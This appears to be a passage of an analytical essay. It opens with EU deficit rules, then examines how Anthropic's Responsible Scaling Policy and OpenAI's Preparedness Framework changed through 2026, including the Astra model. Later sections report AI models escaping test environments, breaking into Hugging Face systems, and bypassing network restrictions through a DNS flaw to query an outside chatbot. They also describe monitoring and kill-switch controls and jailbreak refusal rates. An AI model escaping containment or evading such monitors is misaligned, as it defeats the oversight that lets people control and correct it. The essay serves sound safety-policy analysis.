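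Eleven countries had deficits of 3% or more in 2025, and ten are now in the excessive deficit procedure. On 24 November 2026 the Commission put eight of the ten cases on hold, according to EUbusiness's *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026).

| Country | Deficit in 2025 (% of GDP) | The Commission's position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 5.2 | No further steps for now |
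| France | 5.1 | No further steps for now |
| Hungary | 4.7 | Has not taken effective action |
| Bulgaria | 4.0 | Has not taken effective action |
| Italy | 3.1 | No further steps; may leave in spring 2027 |
| Germany | 2.9 | Over the limit on 2026 forecasts, but no procedure |

Belgium shows how much the change of indicator matters. The Commission expects Belgian spending to grow by 2.2% in 2026, below the ceiling of 2.5%. In 2027 growth will exceed the ceiling, but the defence allowance covers the difference. Belgium therefore complies, although the Commission forecasts a deficit of 5.7% in 2028 on current policies.

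In November 2025 the Commission excused Germany's expected breach because defence spending explained all of it. A year later, defence spending no longer explained the whole breach, but the Commission said the unexplained part was small and the forecast for 2026 uncertain, according to il Giornale's *Vergogna Ue. La Germania sfora, ma per Berlino nessuna procedura di infrazione* (2026). This looks like an excuse, but the Commission had some reason for caution, because the breach forecast for 2025 never happened and Germany finished that year with a deficit of 2.9%.

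The Commission's treatment of Hungary is harder to defend. In June it found that Hungary had taken effective action, although the country's deficit was heading for 7% of GDP in the year it was supposed to fall below 3%. A new government had just inherited the problem and was hoping for the release of frozen EU funds, so the Commission waited until autumn.

Experts disagree about what is wrong with the new system. The European Fiscal Board complained in March that the Commission was applying it too mechanically, with too little attention to the wider economy (Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board warns against “mechanical” application of Stability and Growth Pact*). Gordo, in *The implementation of the revamped European fiscal rules*, worries that independent national budget watchdogs have too small a role, which could make the rules less credible.

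The Council must now vote on Bulgaria, which joined the euro in January 2026. Only the other euro countries take part. Six of them (Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Italy and Slovakia) are in the procedure themselves. Together they have about 45% of the voting population, and a little over 35% is enough to block the decision. They may well support it, since the Commission has not accused any of them of failing to act, but they would be strengthening a precedent that could soon apply to them. If Bulgaria later ignored an order to correct its budget, the 2024 rules would allow a fine of up to 0.05% of GDP every six months, or about €58 million. The reformers made fines smaller partly because they hoped ministers would then be willing to impose them.

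The defence allowance expires in 2028, and Lithuania plans to exceed the 3% limit every year from 2027 to 2029. Daily Baltic's *Kubilius warns Lithuania over planned deficit breaches* (2026) reported that Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner and a former Lithuanian prime minister, has called this unwise when there is no financial crisis. Governments will still have to pay soldiers and maintain new weapons after the allowance ends, so they will have to raise taxes, cut other spending or ask for another extension.

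## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, can change its own safety trigger by a vote of its board, whereas a European government that wants more time to cut its deficit has to persuade other governments. The trigger is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that links dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the policy, the first of its kind, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI.

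For more than two years, Anthropic said it would pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, before any model had triggered a pause.

### Safety levels and the promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms.

| Level | Models | Main safeguards |
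|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously harmless, such as a program that only plays chess | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous knowledge, too unreliable to be useful | Basic security; training the model to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs that the model could copy and sustain itself | Security that would probably stop non-state attackers; release only after experts fail to get dangerous help from the model |
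| ASL-4 and above | To be defined later | To be defined later |

Much of the security was meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards.

Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if a model reached the next level before the safeguards were ready. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. By May 2025, the nearest equivalent was a promise to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about pauses.

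Anthropic aimed to make each test fire while a model was still about a sixfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) away from danger. It tested after every fourfold increase. If a model at 100 units just misses setting off the test, the next test, at 400 units, should therefore fire before the model reaches danger at about 600. In 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer.

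This trigger was fairly complete. But Anthropic assessed the indicator itself, and its board could amend any part of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 before it trained its first ASL-3 model, so that a further trigger would always be in place.

### The trigger fires in May 2025

Anthropic dropped that promise on 31 March 2025, shortly before it would have had to keep it, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. It added more distant thresholds instead, but left most of the safeguards for them unspecified. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, and on 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

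The threshold was the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 could do this. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it.

Anthropic could not rule out the danger, so it added the safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen conversations for attempts to get help with such weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, says it got many departments to cooperate on this work. He also says that nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The trigger had therefore fired on uncertainty alone, and Anthropic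 carried out most of what it required.

Anthropic had changed the list of people its security had to stop. Until 14 May, the list had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders, a category that covers anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

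Anthropic argued that the danger from such a model would come from large numbers of people using it without safeguards. People were more likely to get around the safeguards with a prompt, known as a jailbreak, than by using stolen weights, and few employees could steal the weights anyway.

This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in October 2024, when it last rewrote the standard. By May 2025 the argument was also convenient, since stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access would, as Karnofsky has since said, have been unrealistic in the time available. So Anthropic redefined its commitment, weakening the required action eight days before it was due, though it recorded the change in the policy's changelog.

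### Protection against governments

The next security standard was meant to stop governments from stealing model weights. In version 2.2, Anthropic required at least that standard for any model that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic developed such a model without meeting the standard, it would have to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) split safeguards into two columns, one for the company's own plans and one for "ambitious industry-wide recommendations". It moved protection against governments to the second column, as security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. In the first column, Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 protections and run "moonshot" research projects on better security. The company weakened its promises about future safeguards but, as Williams and Freund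 note, lowered none of those already in place.

The underlying problem was too little time to prepare. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or accepting restrictions that would slow the company about as much.

When the Environment Agency found that the downstream Thames walls would take longer to plan, it could keep its deadline and start earlier. Anthropic was less able to do this because it could not predict when a model would cross the threshold. Unlike the agency, it also had competitors.

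### The threshold for automating AI research

Anthropic worries about automated AI research because it could make every other danger arrive sooner. A model that does the work of AI researchers could help build a more capable model, which could do that work even faster. In 2023 the company mentioned automated research only as a guess at what ASL-4 might involve. It has since defined the threshold for this capability in several ways.

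| Version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speeding up AI progress |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the rate of progress expected without AI's help |
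| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same, except that progress must also be twice as fast as in any sustained period before AI contributed much |

#### Surveying the staff

The entry-level researcher standard was vivid but hard to test. By late 2025 Claude models were passing most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, so the company surveyed 18 employees about Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. None of them thought the model could fully do an entry-level researcher's job.

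The next survey gave a less clear result. Anthropic describes it in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the capabilities and safety report published with the model on 5 February 2026. Of 16 employees, two said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and three more thought it probably could within three months, given better supporting software. Some of these five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then counted nobody as believing the model would meet the standard within three months, and concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

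The five who said yes may well have misunderstood the question, but a follow-up sent only to them could lower the count and not raise it. This is a mild case of explaining away a result, and it had smaller consequences than the old policy's reputation would suggest, because ASL-3 security was already in place and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, the kind of analysis that crossing the threshold would have required. Nineteen days after releasing the model, Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold.

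#### From two years in one to the July wording

Anthropic had used the idea behind the February 2026 threshold since October 2024 to define "dramatic acceleration". It estimated that computing power for training the largest models had grown 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, that better algorithms were worth another factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after the main training run were worth a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold growth a year. Two years of progress in one would therefore be 35², or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

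In February, this distant standard became the only one. Crossing the lower threshold previously required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that its models might pursue goals of their own. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic no longer promises to write one, although its regular risk reports may cover some of the same material.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate of progress the company would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research. It also explained that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. For example, a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run the experiment.

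In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added a second comparison to the doubling test, requiring progress to also be at least twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much. Suppose a measure of AI capability rose by 10 points a year during that period. Growth in computing power then slows, so human researchers alone would now manage only 6 points a year, but with AI's help the measure rises by 13. This meets the April test, because 13 is more than twice 6, but not the July test, which also requires a rise of at least 20.

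Anthropic explained that it wants to detect runaway improvement. If human-driven progress slows as AI-driven progress speeds up, the overall trend may continue. The July wording is also easier to check in one respect, because it includes a rate that people have observed, while the April baseline was a guess about a world without AI researchers.

Even so, AI accounts for more than half of the progress in this example, 7 of the 13 points. A company that relies on AI for most of its research faces new risks, however fast it is moving. A model could tamper with the training of its successor. Anthropic covers that danger under a separate threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Crossing that threshold mainly requires the company to describe the risk in its reports.

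Anthropic has also changed its rule about doubt. In 2025 it had to treat a threshold as crossed unless it could show otherwise. It now considers this threshold met "if we determine" that the conditions hold, so unresolved disagreement among its staff is no longer enough to trigger it.

A May 2026 revision made that year's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. The threshold originally required potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, but the revision lowered this to comparable damage. It also required a model to be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, whereas before the model only had to give a capable team significant help.

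### The competitor clause

Anthropic's policy has always had some kind of escape clause in case competitors act recklessly. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its restrictions and would publish its reasons as far as possible. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

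Anthropic made the clause much broader in October 2024. It now applied if any leading developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because the risk it added "would be small". If it did, it would acknowledge the total risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

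The 2024 clause is close to the excuse Anthropic had rejected a year earlier. The 2023 clause was for using AI to stop a dangerous actor, while the 2024 clause applied whenever a competitor's carelessness made Anthropic's own caution seem pointless.

Anthropic never used either clause. Instead, it built version 3.0 of the policy around the assumption that competitors might not follow. It said it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, and listed two situations in which it would delay development.

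- *Anthropic has a clear lead.* If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- *Every relevant competitor is being careful.* If it has strong evidence that all the others with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.

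According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors were careless, but it now starts with weaker ones that it will raise if competitors are careful or far behind.

The default matters most when Anthropic does not know what its competitors are doing, which it admits will often be the case. Suppose there are four relevant competitors, all of them careful, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. It will have strong evidence about all four only 41% of the time. Without that evidence, the old policy would have kept the strong safeguards in place, but the new policy's promise to match competitors does not apply.

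### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's main argument is that AI safety is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful developer also falls behind the frontier and so loses its ability to do useful safety research and influence policy. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

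In the earlier worked example, stopping became a mistake, even when judged well in advance, once the losses from stopping exceeded the harm it would prevent. Anthropic is in effect claiming that pausing unilaterally would cause losses that large. That may be true. But a company that gave too much weight to this quarter's losses would make the same claim and might sincerely believe it, so readers cannot tell from the argument alone whether Anthropic is such a company.

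Karnofsky's other argument is about honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop developing new models. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements.

Suppose, for example, that releasing a dangerous model without declaring it dangerous would do harm that the company values at 100. If the company would lose 60 by declaring the danger, because a pause follows and prevents the harm, it gains by declaring only when it thinks the chance of danger is above 60%. If it would lose only 5 and declaring still prevents the harm, the threshold falls to 5%. EU governments cut their deficit fines in 2024 for a similar reason.

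However, a less burdensome response usually prevents less harm. If Anthropic replaces the pause with an extra report and an outside review, and these prevent only a tenth of the harm, then declaring is worth the burden of 5 only when the chance of danger is above 50%. The company would be hardly more honest in its reading than before, and most of the protection would be gone.

Another way to reduce the pressure is to have someone else read the indicator. Anthropic's critics have generally welcomed its steps toward this and asked for more.

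Karnofsky also explained why Anthropic did not keep the old policy and use the escape clause when it had to. He expected that invoking the clause would alarm few people and teach other developers to scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. More broadly, he thinks outsiders should judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. But the people who know most about the merits also gain from the loosening, as in Byron Shire and the savings and loan crisis.

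Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, in the same week that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon reached a crisis. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a decision that Anthropic was still fighting in the autumn, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). No public evidence shows that the dispute affected the revision, which Karnofsky says he began pushing for in February 2025.

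### The replies

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to view it more favourably. They set out three choices Anthropic would have had if its safeguards had fallen behind. It could pause and lose ground. It could keep the commitment and invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer something else. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

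They still think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly and therefore believable warning. A company that reports high risk but releases the model anyway will cause less alarm. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

Their most pointed criticism is that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic argues, then Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it is. They also argue that it could have made more commitments that did not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases a model above a certain capability.

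Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI, concentrates on the broken promise in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to act on it, and agrees that nobody should want a company to pause pointlessly just because it once said it would. But he argues that some people decided to work for Anthropic, or to stop criticising it, because they believed the earlier policy would stop the company if its safeguards fell behind.

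Anthropic's staff had encouraged that belief. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the commitment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, told Mowshowitz's readers that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to a mast. The policy was not binding by Elster's test, because the company could always amend it.

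Habryka nonetheless thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. A company can be right to break a promise and still owe something to the people who relied on it, and they have good reason to trust its next promise less. Similarly, in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, once the government has built one levee, its promise not to build another will keep fewer people off the plain.

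### Risk reports and a public roadmap

Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of document. One, the Risk Report, is due every three to six months and covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In it, the company must describe its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify that risk. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

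Williams and Freund particularly value the coverage of internal models, since a model can do harm inside a company before anyone outside has used it. But Anthropic still chooses what to measure and what to redact from the public version.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious but achievable". One is to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats or suspicious behaviour. Another is to build an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. The goals are not "hard commitments", and Anthropic grades its own progress. Karnofsky expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to motivate that progress, as the threat of a pause once did.

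Anthropic keeps old versions of the roadmap online and must list changed and missed goals in each Risk Report, so outsiders have a record to check. The company also says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it cannot meet it. But missing a goal has no fixed consequence, so the roadmap is not a trigger, even though it has indicators and some deadlines.

The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to ask for a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see almost everything in the report. In July Anthropic stopped requiring that all employees with regular clearance receive the fully unredacted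 version and instead required that at least 200 receive it, because the company was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and helped devise the original policy, published one such review, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October 2026. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training methods. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

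METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which made it think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This supports Williams and Freund's worry about self-reporting. It is also a good argument for the new system, because under the old one, people outside Anthropic might never have seen the examples. But METR could only publish its opinion. Any conclusion that depends on the models' limited abilities will also stop holding as the models improve, and there is no rule for what Anthropic must do when that happens.

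### The delay of November 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to the policy saying it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require a pause. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of that kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

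Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay. By that estimate, the world as a whole would gain little time, but Anthropic's own security and alignment work could still benefit from the full six weeks.

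The delay weakens the cynical view that Anthropic would never slow down unless forced to. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, and six weeks is at least a step towards that. The delay is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do under pressure, because no threshold had been crossed and the company chose the timing, the length and which work to stop.

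Competitors, governments and Anthropic's own investors could have planned for a pause that the policy required, but they could not have planned for this delay, and they do not know what would cause another. Amodei said training would begin no earlier than January, but he did not name a published test that Anthropic must pass first.

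## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Astra model

Three months before Anthropic's delay, OpenAI slowed work on a new model, Astra, because of a threshold in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had published this safety framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version required the company to "halt further development" of any model that reached the highest danger level, Critical, until it had worked out suitable safeguards.

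Astra was the first model to reach Critical. OpenAI paused some of the work on it, continued the rest, and announced that it would revise the framework. By October the public was using the model as GPT-6 Astra.

### What High and Critical required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. Each model got two grades in each area, one without safeguards and one with them. The grade with safeguards determined what OpenAI could do with the model.

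OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the two lower levels and the second grade. The company now had to judge whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a High model | Only if safeguards bring its grade down to medium | Only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
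| Developing a Critical model | Only if safeguards bring its grade down to high | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards, which must then sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Critical in cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help | Doing so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outsiders test models or safeguards if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |
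| Safety drills | Recommended at least once a year | "Deprioritized" |

In both versions, a model could also reach Critical in cybersecurity by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

The revision did not loosen everything. OpenAI had a good reason to drop the second grade, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will look harmless in a test until someone finds a jailbreak. The new cybersecurity threshold was also easier for a model to reach than the old one, which required finding flaws in all the world's software, something no model is likely to do.

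The halt rule is weaker than it looks, however. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI needed a better test result before it could continue. The 2025 version instead required it to have "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard", which it could do by writing a document. OpenAI would then have to meet that standard, but it would judge for itself whether it had. It left the Critical standards blank and said it expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". Anthropic had made a firmer promise about its own next safety level and dropped it two weeks before OpenAI published the 2025 version.

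The 2023 version also gave OpenAI more lead time. In one example, staff discover a better prompting method and forecast that a model will reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months, when it finishes training. OpenAI stops training until safeguards are in place, and an outside auditor, if a qualified one is available, confirms that they are sufficient. The 2025 version requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI expects to reach Critical, but it requires a halt only once the model reaches that level.

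OpenAI mentioned the safety drills in the 2025 change log but not the weaker commitment to outside audits. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of a Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, still makes the final decision on any model, and the board can reverse it.

### When a rival is less careful

The 2025 version added a clause for the case in which another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in the same area, on three conditions:

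- It judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI says the third condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, but it wouldn't prevent much on its own. If a rival's safeguards stopped 20% of attempts at misuse and OpenAI's stopped 90%, the condition would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 21%.

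The first condition is stricter, but it has the same weakness as Anthropic's 2024 competitor clause. Suppose the rival's model creates a 10% chance of a severe attack each year, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add half a percentage point. OpenAI might reasonably call that a small increase. If five developers each reasoned this way, together they would add 2.5 points, a quarter of the original risk.

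Competitors can affect OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models that other companies have already released. A careless rival's release could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards as part of an ordinary judgement, which OpenAI would not have to announce as an adjustment.

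OpenAI did not invoke the clause for Astra. It said that Astra's safeguards met the normal standard.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's cybersecurity trigger first fired in February 2026, when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as reaching the framework's High level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required. It argued that this broke a new California law, which holds large developers to their published frameworks.

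OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work for long periods without human direction, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

The framework's wording favours the complaint. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of models that are High in cybersecurity, and it attaches no condition about autonomy to that requirement. The condition appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the danger that a model with both cybersecurity ability and autonomy could get around the barriers and monitoring that keep it under control.

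OpenAI may still have described its intention accurately, since a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to escape. But an appendix to the framework already lists "lack of autonomous capability", supported by test results, as one of the arguments that can satisfy the requirement. OpenAI could have accepted that the rule applied and then made that argument. Saying instead that the rule did not apply was a form of redefinition, because it narrowed the required action without changing the framework's text.

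The disputed rule addressed a real danger. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Astra, August to November 2026

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and paused some work on it |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week training pause and said it would revise the framework |
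| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and said Astra was safe enough to release |
| 20 September to 1 October | Stopped training and testing its most capable models |
| 28 September | Published guidelines for safety cases |
| 18 November | Described its controls from training to release |

#### The first pause

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, it acted without waiting for proof. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of the model's weights and began monitoring Astra wherever it worked as an agent. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*,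 Constantin (2026) suggested that no leading developer had slowed down before because of what its own model could do.

However, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, which is less than halting development. It could have argued that "cannot rule out" does not mean "reached", or that the new controls were the missing Critical standard. It made neither argument publicly, and none of its three posts about Astra in August and September mentioned the halt rule.

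The longer pause is harder to credit to the framework. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and software rewards the better attempts.) OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra. Its next post, *Path to Astra* (2026), linked the two-week pause to the breach. OpenAI might therefore have paused for those two weeks even if Astra had been nowhere near the threshold.

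The new monitoring can be traced more directly to the threshold. After the breach, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models used tools. On 7 August, because of the possible Critical rating, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems. If those systems find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

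OpenAI estimated the extra computing at roughly 20% of the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. If half of a company's computing were monitored inference, the extra would equal 10% of the total. Even so, this is a continuing expense that a company under commercial pressure would like to avoid. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI does not plan to pass the expense on directly to customers, and predicts lower profit margins.

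In the same post, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release, and to suit more capable models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this a rewrite. The old version had a gap, because most of its procedures covered models OpenAI was about to release, and the breach happened during testing. But OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it promised this update after one probably had.

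#### The Critical rating and the release

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. In OpenAI's tests, the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running it. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a well-defended operating system. In another test, it found and used two unknown flaws that nobody had asked it to find.

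In the same post, OpenAI set out the safeguards a Critical model needed and said that Astra had them. The safeguards had to stop malicious users from getting help with serious attacks, and to detect and contain the model quickly if it acted without authorisation. This was the closest OpenAI had come to publishing a Critical standard for cybersecurity, and outsiders learned of it on the same day that OpenAI said Astra met it. Four days earlier, the company had restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra.

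Some of the evidence for the safeguards was encouraging. OpenAI tested whether models would try to break into surrounding systems when given very hard tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra also refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier model.

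An attacker can try more than once, though. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also relies on other safeguards, including classifiers that screen conversations and investigators who look for abusive accounts.

OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, which only a small group of testers would get at first, with more defenders to follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate work by businesses and government agencies trying to fix their own weaknesses. The safeguards could also interrupt customers whose work had nothing to do with security. OpenAI accepted these drawbacks when it released the model, which is some evidence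 that the Critical rating mattered.

#### The second pause

On 20 September an internal research model got around OpenAI's network restrictions during training by exploiting a flaw in the settings of the system that translates internet names into addresses. It then sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese news report, the monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that.

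Detection worked well, but the response took far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August for its most serious alerts. Part of the problem was technical. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that a kill switch had failed. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

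No capability threshold required this pause, yet it was broader than the pause of 7 August, when the framework's most serious trigger had probably fired. OpenAI seems to have stopped more work in response to escapes than in response to a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities. That is understandable, because an escape reveals a specific fault to repair, but the framework was meant to make the company act before anything went wrong.

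#### Safety cases and faster shutdowns

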